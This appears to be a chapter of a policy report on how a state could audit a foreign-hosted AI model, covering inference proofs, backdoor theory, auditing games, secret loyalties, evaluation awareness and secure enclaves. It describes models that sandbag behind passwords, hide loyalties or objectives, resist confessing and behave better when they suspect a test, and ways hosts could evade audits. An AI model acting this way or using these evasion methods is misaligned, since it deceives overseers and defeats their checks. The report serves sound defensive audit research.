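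This is possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose the host says that X times Y equals Z. The checker picks a random column of numbers r and compares X(Yr) with Zr. If Z is correct, the two always agree. If Z is wrong and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, they agree with probability at most 1/p, which is tiny when p is large. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, computing Z the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications, while the check takes 300 million.

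Proof systems use more elaborate checks of this type on matrices that the host has committed to but keeps hidden. They can derive the random numbers from a hash of the host's commitments, so the host can't know them before it commits.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to audits. Its method proves that a model produced the reported outputs over a whole test set, so outsiders can verify a benchmark score while the weights stay private. B could choose the questions, and the host could not make up the results.

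The obstacle was the time needed to produce a proof. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, according to figures that Karvonen and colleagues cite. Each pass yields one token, so proving a 2,000-token answer would have taken more than 18 days.

By late 2026 proving had become much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the firm StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one Nvidia H100 chip proves about 110 tokens a second, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. Constantin (2026), in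 *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only previous system to handle this model needed 14.3 hours for the same number of tokens.

The host commits to the weights once, which takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. To check a request of 1,024 tokens, B would download about 19 MB and need some 20 seconds on an ordinary processor. Proving an answer takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as producing it. Few hosts would do that for every query, but proving a random one in a thousand would add only 7% to 9% to the total chip time. Attestation by a secure enclave takes less computation than a proof, with an overhead below 11% for common operations in *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), but B would have to trust the hardware.

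A computer has checked FlashProve's security proofs. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise an exact match between its paper, the protocol in those proofs and the code that runs, so B's experts would have to compare all three. The host also has reason for caution, because nobody has formally verified the program FlashProve uses to produce proofs, and a mistake there could reveal something about the weights.

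A more basic difficulty is that these proofs cover a different version of the model from the one that serves users. Song explains that the proved version calculates with integers, while the one that serves users works with rounded decimals. On long texts the two can give different answers, and then even an honest host can't prove its answer. *Sable* (2026) specifies every rounding step exactly and has proved runs of a model with 32 billion weights, using a similar amount of computation per weight. However, its proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so a host that wanted to protect its weights could not use it.

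*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster method. The host commits to every intermediate value in a Merkle tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then opens the values along one path through the network. But each 3.4 MB proof also contains some of the weights, so B could slowly collect them.

Song's own system keeps the weights hidden and proves random samples of what the serving software computed. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, k samples detect it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. By default σ is one half, and each of three groups gets 105 samples because a cheating host could retry in private until the samples missed the bad work. Even so, the host could skip just under half the work every time and still pass. Lowering σ to a tenth requires about 6.6 times as much proving. Song's system also does not cover small changes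 made to the text after it was correctly computed, and one altered sentence in a trade brief could be exactly what B needs to detect. A proof on a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of chip time, and the zero-knowledge argument for that version is still incomplete.

### What a clean test record proves

The same formula shows how much B can learn about safety from tests that find nothing wrong. If the model fails on a fraction p of queries, the chance that n independent tests all find no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. B can rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n, so B can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

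With 10,000 clean tests, the bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If the members send the model a billion queries a day, that allows up to 300,000 failures a day. To bring the figure down to one a day, B would need three billion clean tests. A bound of 0.03% may be fine for a chatbot that sometimes gets a date wrong, but it is a poor guarantee for a model that controls part of a power grid.

Sampling works much better against a host that cheats often than against one that cheats rarely. If the host serves another model for one query in ten, proofs or reruns of 29 randomly chosen queries will catch it with 95% probability. If it does so for one query in a million, say only for B's trade ministry in the week of a negotiation, B needs about three million proofs or reruns for the same probability.

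All of this assumes that B draws its tests at random from the queries the model will face. If B tests with exam questions in English but its ministries send long files in another language, the 0.03% bound applies only to exam questions. The tests also have to be independent. If B asks 100 questions in 100 wordings each, but whether the model fails depends on the question and not the wording, the 10,000 tests count as only 100, and the bound is 3%.

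The bound does not hold if the model or the host can recognise a test. The failure rate on tests may then be zero whatever the rate in use, and running more tests does not help B. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the related point that random spot checks miss faults on inputs that hardly ever occur, and that a dishonest developer can deliberately place a fault on such inputs.

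### Backdoors that testing and inspection cannot find

The paper illustrates this with a bank that hires a dishonest supplier to write a program that judges loan applications. The program is accurate on every test. But the supplier has kept a secret key that lets it tell a customer how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the bank approves the loan. Such a mechanism is called a backdoor.

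Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a backdoor to any model using digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The altered model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered and original models differ, and cryptographers believe that no efficient method of forging one exists. This result covers black-box access, so someone with the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

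The paper proves a stronger result for two simple kinds of model. A developer can run the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. An auditor who had the finished weights and all the training data still could not efficiently tell the result from an honestly trained model. The proof shows that any efficient way to tell them apart would also solve a mathematical problem that specialists believe to be intractable, such as one involving lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

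The models in this second result have a single hidden layer, and researchers have since tried to extend it to models closer to a frontier system. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models with program obfuscation, which scrambles code so that nobody can work out how it functions. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that the construction is far from practical and that even its honest models must contain obfuscated parts. B could refuse a model with such parts. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, proved undetectability for image classifiers of standard design, again assuming that a certain mathematical problem is hard.

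Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions, which two other researchers had pointed out to them: people without the key could manipulate the model at least as effectively as the key's holder. Their own backdoor works in networks with many layers and gives the holder an enormous advantage. The holder can change any input drastically while the output stays almost the same, which could, for example, hide a dangerous item from a detector.

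Even with unlimited computing power, an auditor could not prove that someone had planted this backdoor. Honest models of the same type also contain such hidden patterns, but nobody knows where they are. The backdoored model's weights are almost as likely to come out of honest training as an honest model's, and the difference is what the developer knows. The proof by Bogdanov and colleagues requires three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither exaggerate nor flatten differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Today's large language models learn their first layer, so the theorem does not apply to them.

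So nobody has proved that a host could hide an undetectable loyalty in an ordinary frontier model. The theorems rule out any general method that finds every backdoor in every kind of model, so a copy of the weights would not settle B's doubt about hidden loyalty. But the theorems concern backdoors activated by a secret trigger. If the model constantly tilted its trade advice towards the host, its ordinary answers would change, and B could measure the change with enough well-chosen questions.

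B could also try to prevent a backdoor during training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the developer prove it ran the agreed algorithm using random numbers it could not choose. Members could produce those numbers together. Each picks a number in secret and publishes a hash of it, then they all reveal their numbers and add them modulo some fixed number. If at least one member chose at random and everyone reveals, nobody controls the sum.

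Proving the training itself is harder. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) can prove training for models with up to 13 billion weights, but takes 131 seconds for a stretch of 512 tokens. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens, so this would be practical only for spot checks. Goldwasser and colleagues add that the approach suits a developer who only supplies computing power. A developer who also designs the training could build the loyalty into the recipe, and the proof would still confirm that the host followed it correctly. B would therefore also need to examine the data and code.

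Retraining the finished model a little does not reliably remove backdoors, because the signature backdoors survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. A developer who knows about the noise can design a trigger that still works despite it.

### What leaks out through the audit

The host will ask how much of the model B could extract through the audit results. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 10¹² bytes. If the host approves 10 MB (10⁷ bytes) of audit output a day, copying the whole model would take 10⁵ days, or about 274 years, even if every byte of every report secretly encoded weights. Ten members with the same allowance could do it together in about 27 years. A pass or fail mark takes one bit, so the results of 10,000 tests fit into 1,250 bytes.

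One FlashProve proof is larger than the daily 10 MB limit, but the host could exempt it if its zero-knowledge property holds, because B then couldn't extract any weights from it. The lightweight proofs that contain weights would have to count toward the limit.

Ordinary answers are a much wider channel for leaking the weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers an attacker who controls a server and hides the weights in its normal replies by choosing between plausible words. With enough traffic, the attacker could extract a terabyte in about a day. The paper's defence reruns the replies with the same seed, as in Token-DiFR, which leaves the attacker so few words to choose from that the theft takes more than 200 days. The machine that does the rerunning could therefore help B check the model's identity and help the host protect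 the weights, which should make it easier for them to agree on one.

None of these figures limits distillation, the training of a second model on the first one's answers. The 274-year figure applies to copying the weights file, which an imitator doesn't need. It can start from an open model that already has most of the necessary abilities and train it only on the better model's answers to hard tasks. 10 MB of plain text holds about 5,000 answers of 2,000 characters, so a year of audits at 10 MB a day would yield about 1.8 million examples. Whether that is enough depends on the questions and on the imitator's own model, not on the size of the host's. The host could reduce the risk by releasing scores from the audit instead of full answers, but it can't do that with the answers it sends to B's ministries every day.

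## What experiments show about auditing with and without a model's internals

The theorems on undetectable backdoors describe the hardest case, and a host may not be able to hide a backdoor that well. Experiments better show how B would fare against an ordinary hidden flaw. In these experiments, auditors with different kinds of access search for a planted flaw without knowing what it is. Comparing their results gives an estimate of what B would lose if it could only query the model.

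### The case against black-box audits

At the start of 2024, outside auditors of leading models mostly sent questions and read the answers, as far as the public knew. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was not enough. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a filter removes a dangerous answer before B receives it, B doesn't know whether the model itself is safe. And a developer who learns the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

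With white-box access, an auditor can also compute gradients, which show how a tiny change to each number in the input would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that cause a failure. The auditor can study the activations for signs of what the model is representing, and can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether hidden abilities appear.

Casper and colleagues call it "de facto white-box access" when auditors can do all this but cannot copy the weights. B would want this arrangement from an enclave or from a visit to the host's machines. They also recommend outside-the-box access, which includes the developer's own test results. Their paper relies on a review of existing research and predates the contests between auditors.

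### Two contests between human teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the first well-known auditing contest in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the way AI systems are graded, then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective, and that the only team without the weights or the training data did not.

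The result fits the 2024 argument, but it is weak evidence about the weights in particular. The three successful teams also had the training data, so we can't tell from the contest whether B should ask for the weights or the data. There were also only four teams, so if access made no difference and one team failed by chance, there was still a one in four probability that it would be the team without access.

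*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, organised by the UK AI Security Institute, in which auditors also had to avoid false positives. A model sandbags when it deliberately performs below its true ability. A "red team" prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a "blue team" of three or four people had to identify those two.

The red team used passwords to control when some models showed their full ability. One model, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on most tasks unless its input began with a secret string. Another, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was a two-space indentation, instead of the usual four, in the list of available software tools. The red team also gave some models harmless oddities, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, to attract suspicion.

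A host could use this trick for withholding by giving every member the same model and keeping the password for itself. B's ministries would then get weaker performance than the host from identical weights. A hash of the weights would still match, and a proof that those weights produced B's answers would still be valid.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It read transcripts, tried many prompts and used probes, which are small classifiers, to score the models' activations for deception. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

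Most of the mistakes came from black-box methods. Cedar had learned to reproduce the smaller model's probabilities for each next word, so its errors looked like those of a genuinely weak model. Different prompts improved some innocent models more than they improved Cedar. The blue team also found the behaviour of one innocent model suspicious because they expected a model of its size to do better, but it was a small public model padded with layers that did nothing.

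The probes did better. They correctly gave Cedar high deception scores on many tasks, but the blue team didn't trust the scores enough to act on them. It had some reason for caution, since the probes also reacted to the double negatives in an innocent model, and the team couldn't tell a correct warning from a false one. The probes failed altogether on Oak.

For the second phase, the blue team received another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It trained four of the five models, each on a single correct solution to a test task, and checked whether the model's score on that test jumped. Cedar's did, and the team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team still judged only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time before trying this fine-tuning on the hacking exercises. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score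 rose by about 35 percentage points.

Fine-tuning on the task being tested restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it didn't always show which models had been sandbagging. One model that wasn't sandbagging also gained ten points on a science test. Training on a different task helped restore Cedar's performance but not Oak's, because Oak underperformed on only one kind of work. B would therefore need to fine-tune on every kind of task it cares about, using examples of good answers for each. This is feasible for mathematics and code but hard for trade advice, where B may not know what an honest adviser would have said.

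### When black-box tools found more

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, which let them repeat the audit thousands of times. They built 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. One of these behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or invented documents describing it, and then received one of two kinds of training against confessing.

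The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box tools that used a second AI model to produce a wide range of prompts:

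| Tool | What the audited model has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Continue a raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling | Write the next message from the user | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | Continue an answer whose opening the auditor wrote | 51.6% |

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four points on models with the stronger training against confessing. The worst tool altered the activations to make the model more honest. The models then often confessed to faults they didn't have, the agent followed false leads, and the agent's overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

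One hidden behaviour resembled a hidden loyalty, in that the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. User sampling worked in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. If B tried the same on a shared model and it kept inventing users from the host's foreign ministry, B would know to investigate how the model treats that ministry's staff.

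But these black-box tools need more access than B's ministries have, because an ordinary chat service wraps each message in its own format and doesn't let the customer write the start of the answer. B would have to ask the host for a less restricted connection. This should be easier to get than access to activations, and the result in *AuditBench* suggests it could be more useful.

Internals may still be useful, because they sometimes contained relevant information that the agent failed to use. In one case, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts pointed to competitive programming problems. The hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger AI model or a patient human expert might have followed the clue. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

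Other comparisons are also mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on probes, cites studies in which probes matched or beat black-box monitors, for instance at detecting models that gave deliberately false answers to dangerous requests. It also cites work in which probes were ineffective on a model with a hidden goal. Probes seem to be better at detecting false statements than hidden goals, so they might miss advice to B's trade ministry in which every sentence was true but the selection of facts favoured the host.

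### A planted loyalty

Researchers often call a hidden loyalty a "secret loyalty" and call the actor it serves the "principal". *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* includes a hostile state among the possible principals. It also mentions a widely used frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a model already in use can lean towards one person without its users being told, though it doesn't prove that anyone planned a loyalty.

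Lamerton and Roger (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three sizes of Qwen, an open model, to favour one politician. The models encouraged users who expressed extreme views and were considering an act that would benefit the politician, such as sabotage or political violence. Otherwise they behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

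The auditors had five levels of knowledge. At the lowest level, they knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At intermediate levels, they knew what triggered the loyalty or whom it served, and at the highest level they knew both. They used five black-box techniques, including direct questions and prefilling, and collected 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level.

Auditors who did not know the principal found nothing, even when they knew the trigger. When they knew the principal, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers, depending on the size of the model. B would be in a similar position to these auditors because it has an obvious suspect. At 10%, three answers out of 30 would reveal the loyalty, which could be enough to start an investigation. But when the researchers mixed the examples that taught the loyalty into a larger amount of ordinary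 training data, as a careful host might, the rate dropped to one answer in 30 or none. The loyalty still appeared in 55% to 65% of the conversations designed to trigger it.

Lamerton and Roger suggest testing possible principals and triggers in combination. B would have only a few principals to test: the host, its close allies and perhaps the company that built the model. But there are many possible triggers, such as a topic, a language, a ministry's letterhead or a date, and each combination needs a few dozen conversations. B would also need to run the same tests with other countries in the host's place, because untrained models sometimes gave answers that looked loyal too.

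Checking the training data worked better. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate 100 random training conversations from 1 to 5 for how worrying they were. When one in eight conversations was poisoned, five of the seven with the top rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, three got the top rating, and one of those was poisoned. The samples are small, but a single poisoned conversation can justify a closer look, and the auditor can read it to see what the loyalty is about.

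This method has its own weaknesses. The host might give B a cleaned copy of the data, so B would need proof that the model was trained on what it received. Lamerton and Roger cite other research showing that developers can pass on a trait through data that looks harmless. They did not test white-box methods but encourage others to try them on the same models.

### Models that notice the test

All of these experiments assume that a model behaves the same way in an audit as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes that assumption less certain. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors who can read this reasoning sometimes find a model speculating that it is being tested. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), the developers' own reports describe this in Anthropic's Opus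 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark.

Apollo, which tests models for deception, edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to find out whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour. Removing passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. So o3 behaved better when it suspected a test, and an ordinary audit would have underestimated its rate of covert actions.

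Awareness can also be present without appearing in the written reasoning. Anthropic studied its Mythos Preview model using probes and a tool that translates activations into words, and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. A newer tool of the same kind found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. These figures depend on the tools reading the activations correctly, and the British game showed how easily a probe can react to the wrong thing.

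A stronger check is to change the activations and see how the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misconduct became more common. B could not do this or edit the model's reasoning through a normal connection.

Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need the model's full written reasoning, a version with fewer safeguards, permission to fine-tune, and access to activations. If a developer can turn down a model's awareness of tests, outside evaluators should be able to as well. Apollo would benefit from this access in its own work, and its figures don't fully support its advice to assume that awareness always distorts black-box results. But the experiment with o3 is good evidence that the distortion can be large. This partly weakens the case for black-box tools, because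 a tool that finds a planted flaw in *AuditBench* may do worse on a model that recognises the tool.

B does have one advantage over a commercial tester. Its ministries produce real work every day, so B could build tests from old files that look exactly like new ones, and a model would find it hard to tell these tests from ordinary use. However, running the tests would reveal the files to the host, and B could not safely include a test in which the model could damage a real system.

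### Access levels for the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which is no clearer than "sufficient". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three levels of access to make the term more precise, and matches them to three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The proposal has no legal force. The methods in the table combine its definitions with the classification by Casper and colleagues.

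| Level | What the auditor gets | Methods it permits | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Queries and answers, sometimes with the written reasoning; minimal information | Test sets, attacks by prompt, reading transcripts | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Some internals, such as word probabilities or selected activations; substantial information | The above, plus attacks guided by probabilities, and probes if activations are included | Significant jumps in ability |
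| AL3, "more innovative" | Activations, gradients and fine-tuning; comprehensive information | The above, plus gradient-based attacks, detailed study of the internals, fine-tuning and fuller checks on training data | Very large jumps, or when the decision to release depends on the result |

B could use these levels in a treaty, but it should list fine-tuning, training data and activations separately rather than accept a level as a package. Fine-tuning, the method that exposed Cedar, is available only at AL3. The check that worked best on the planted loyalty required the training data but no access to the model's internals. If the host offered AL2, B would not get fine-tuning and might not get the training data. It might get some activations, for which the experimental results are mixed, or only word probabilities. B should also ask for a version of the model without the trained-in refusals,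 which Charnock and colleagues treat as compatible with black-box access.

The host has reasons to resist even the middle level. An auditor may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from its word probabilities. A version without refusals could help a dishonest auditor plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks by letting auditors use the internals through a controlled interface, without direct access to the weights. The host could do the fine-tuning itself on examples that B supplies, but B would then have to trust the host to do so properly, unless the work took place inside an enclave.

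Their proposal also covers time, which should have its own clause in the project's agreement. Apollo and the British institute had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the sandbagging game, the blue team spent 240 person-hours, equal to a week and a half of full-time work for four people, and still ran out of time before the test that would probably have exposed Oak. Charnock and colleagues describe a range from no access before release to more than 20 working days. B should aim for the upper end, at least for the first version of the model.

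### How a state's flaw might differ from a planted one

A determined host could probably hide a flaw better than these researchers did. Most of them added the flaw by briefly training a finished model further. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this changes a small and readable part of the model, so the flaw may be easier to find than one that developed throughout training. The British institute also barred its red team from training models to defeat probes and similar tools. A host would face no such rule and would know what tools B's auditors use.

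The choice of training also strongly affects how hard a model is to audit. In *AuditBench*, the hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had then received the stronger training against confessing. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The researchers have published this training method, so a host with something to hide could use it.

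A host could also make the trigger rarer. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a backdoor with two triggers that must appear together, such as the style of American software and the name of a particular company. Testers are unlikely to combine them by accident. The paper also cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. A random sample of 100 documents from a training set of a billion would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including any of those 250, so B would have to run its monitor over the whole set.

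However, a useful loyalty may be harder to plant than a simple backdoor. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 training examples to make a model give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, but about 60,000 to give it a loyalty. More examples give anyone monitoring the training data more to find. Banerjee and Aarne believe current models lack the awareness and initiative to scheme for a foreign power across many situations without a trigger. They also expect auditors to find a constant political bias fairly easily, because it shows up in ordinary tests.

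Some planted flaws may be harder to detect than real ones. The sandbagging models had learned to underperform automatically, so they did not need to reason about it. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might do so in written reasoning that an auditor could read. Taylor and colleagues consider this possible but add that such a model might also adapt to resist the audit.

The experiments provide the least evidence about false alarms. Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted flaw, and the agent was allowed ten guesses. B's model might have no flaw, and an auditor who raises ten suspicions about an innocent host will cause a diplomatic problem. The sandbagging game included three models that were not sandbagging. The blue team wrongly flagged all three in the first phase and still flagged two after it was allowed to fine-tune. Ten models and one blue team are too few to calculate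 a reliable error rate. B would need a second kind of evidence before accusing its host, such as a suspicious set of training examples that matches the model's behavior.

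## Trials of secure enclaves that hide the weights from the tester and the tests from the owner

Several of the methods that worked in these experiments require one side to expose private material to the other. Fine-tuning requires access to the host's weights, checking the training data requires access to that data, and realistic tests built from ministry files would show those files to the host. A secure enclave should let both sides put their secrets into the same computer and take out only an agreed result. Engineers have tried this on language models since 2024, first with public stand-ins for the secrets and in 2026 with a commercial Google model.

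### How an enclave works

If you run a program on someone else's computer, the owner can read everything in its memory. The owner can also run a different program and send you invented results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) calls these the problems of privacy and veracity. Enclaves address both with secrets that exist only inside the chip.

The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key, with which it signs statements, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the public keys of its genuine chips, so a valid signature should mean that a real chip made it. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign the certificates, a valid signature no longer guarantees this.

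When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops. An administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. AI models run mostly on graphics chips (GPUs), so Nvidia has extended the protection to its recent GPUs. Data stays encrypted on its way between the main processor and the GPUs.

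B also needs to know what software is running. A computer starts in layers, from firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the test. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control, and the chip signs the resulting list of hashes. The signed list, called the attestation, includes a public key that the enclave has just created, which ties B's encrypted connection to this particular enclave and its software.

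A hash alone shows B only that some fixed program is running. To identify the program, B needs the source code and a *reproducible build*, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets a bit-for-bit identical file. B can then compile the code itself and compare the hashes, or rely on a member it trusts to do so. Every honest party gets the same result, so a single published mismatch exposes a substitution.

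Before B sends its test questions, it checks the chip's signature and compares all the hashes. It also includes a random number in its request so the host can't answer with an old attestation. The host makes the same checks before it sends the weights, so neither side has to rely on the other's result.

The lowest layers of software are an exception. Intel and AMD do not publish the source code for these layers, so both sides have to trust the manufacturer. Attestation also can't show that the software is free of flaws or backdoors, as *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out.

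Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of high severity, in a WhatsApp service that processes private data in enclaves. In one case, the system loaded some settings after taking the hashes, so a malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used them to load other code while the attestation still looked correct. B's experts would have to look for mistakes like this in whatever software the project used.

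### One evaluation from agreement to result

An ordinary enclave protects one customer from the owner of the computer, but a double-blind evaluation has two customers who also keep secrets from each other. Protecting both is fairly easy if they can each read all the code, because they can check that it sends out only the result. But the host's code for running the model may contain trade secrets, and B's grading code may reveal what B is looking for.

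Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side black out parts of its code. A check inside the enclave then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, such as matrix addition or multiplication. These functions are public and cannot send data anywhere. B doesn't learn the order in which the host's model uses them, but it knows that the hidden code can't send B's questions to the host.

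Suppose B's health ministry wants to know how often the model recommends a wrong dose, and has 2,000 questions drawn from real patient files. B and the host first agree on the test and on which results the enclave will release, such as the share of wrong answers for each type of drug. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it, and can switch it off but has no other special powers.

Both sides then request the attestation and check it. Each can upload a mock version of its secret, which the other side uses to write and debug its code. The host might supply a dummy model that accepts the same inputs as the real one, and B might supply invented patient records in the right format. Without the dummy model, B's programmers couldn't see why their code failed on the real one, which they are not allowed to look at.

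Next, the host uploads the weights and B uploads the questions, each with its own code. Each party reviews the parts of the other's code that it can see, and nothing runs until both approve. The enclave then puts the questions to the model, grades the answers and releases the result to one or both parties. Finally, it shuts down, which erases the temporary memory key.

### Two trials on public models

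OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the PySyft software for such evaluations, ran the first trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe the test in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. It used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. The enclave ran on an Nvidia H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

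Agreeing on the computation, approving it and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to move the files, run the test and deliver the result, and people spent the rest reviewing and approving. The researcher could see the model's whole design, which a real developer would want to hide. So the trial tested the procedure between two organisations, but provided little evidence of whether the enclave could protect something valuable.

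Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a more complete system and measured its cost. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered exam questions, summaries and attempts to provoke toxic answers. Their Amazon cloud enclaves ran only on ordinary processors, so they had to round the weights to 4 bits to make the model small enough to run.

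| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, in an enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave made the model only about 10% slower, but it more than doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine. Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that figure is for a processor without the enclave. At 1.84 tokens a second, a test that produces 100,000 tokens takes 15 hours. Nearly all of this slowness comes from running without a GPU, so it mostly disappears on newer hardware.

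The rounded model also got 51.4% of the exam questions right, compared with 58.9% for the full model on the GPU. The system can attest that a rounded copy came from the original weights, but B would still have tested a slightly different model from the one its ministries use.

The design helps B most after the audit, when B's ministries could check that the model answering them was the one B's experts had approved. The enclave publishes a signed record linking the model's hash to the test's hash and result. Ordinary users then also reach the model through an enclave, which loads the weights only if their hash matches the record. Each answer comes with a statement linking it to the query, the model and the audit result.

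### The test of a Google model

In 2026, two outside organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. Both the model's weights and the test questions really were secret. The testers were AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute. Google announced the tests in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), and Trask, Messing and colleagues describe them in a technical report.

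The enclave ran on a rented machine in Google's own cloud, with an Intel processor and a single 80 GB H100 GPU. AVERI's prompts, which no model had ever processed, came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They were requests for help with cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm, violent crime, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Singapore's institute wrote private prompts to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

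AVERI held the keys to its prompts and the model's answers, and its staff graded the answers, so Google did not grade its own model. This also meant that full answers, not just scores, left the enclave. Google could accept this for a model it sells to the public anyway, but a host worried about distillation might not.

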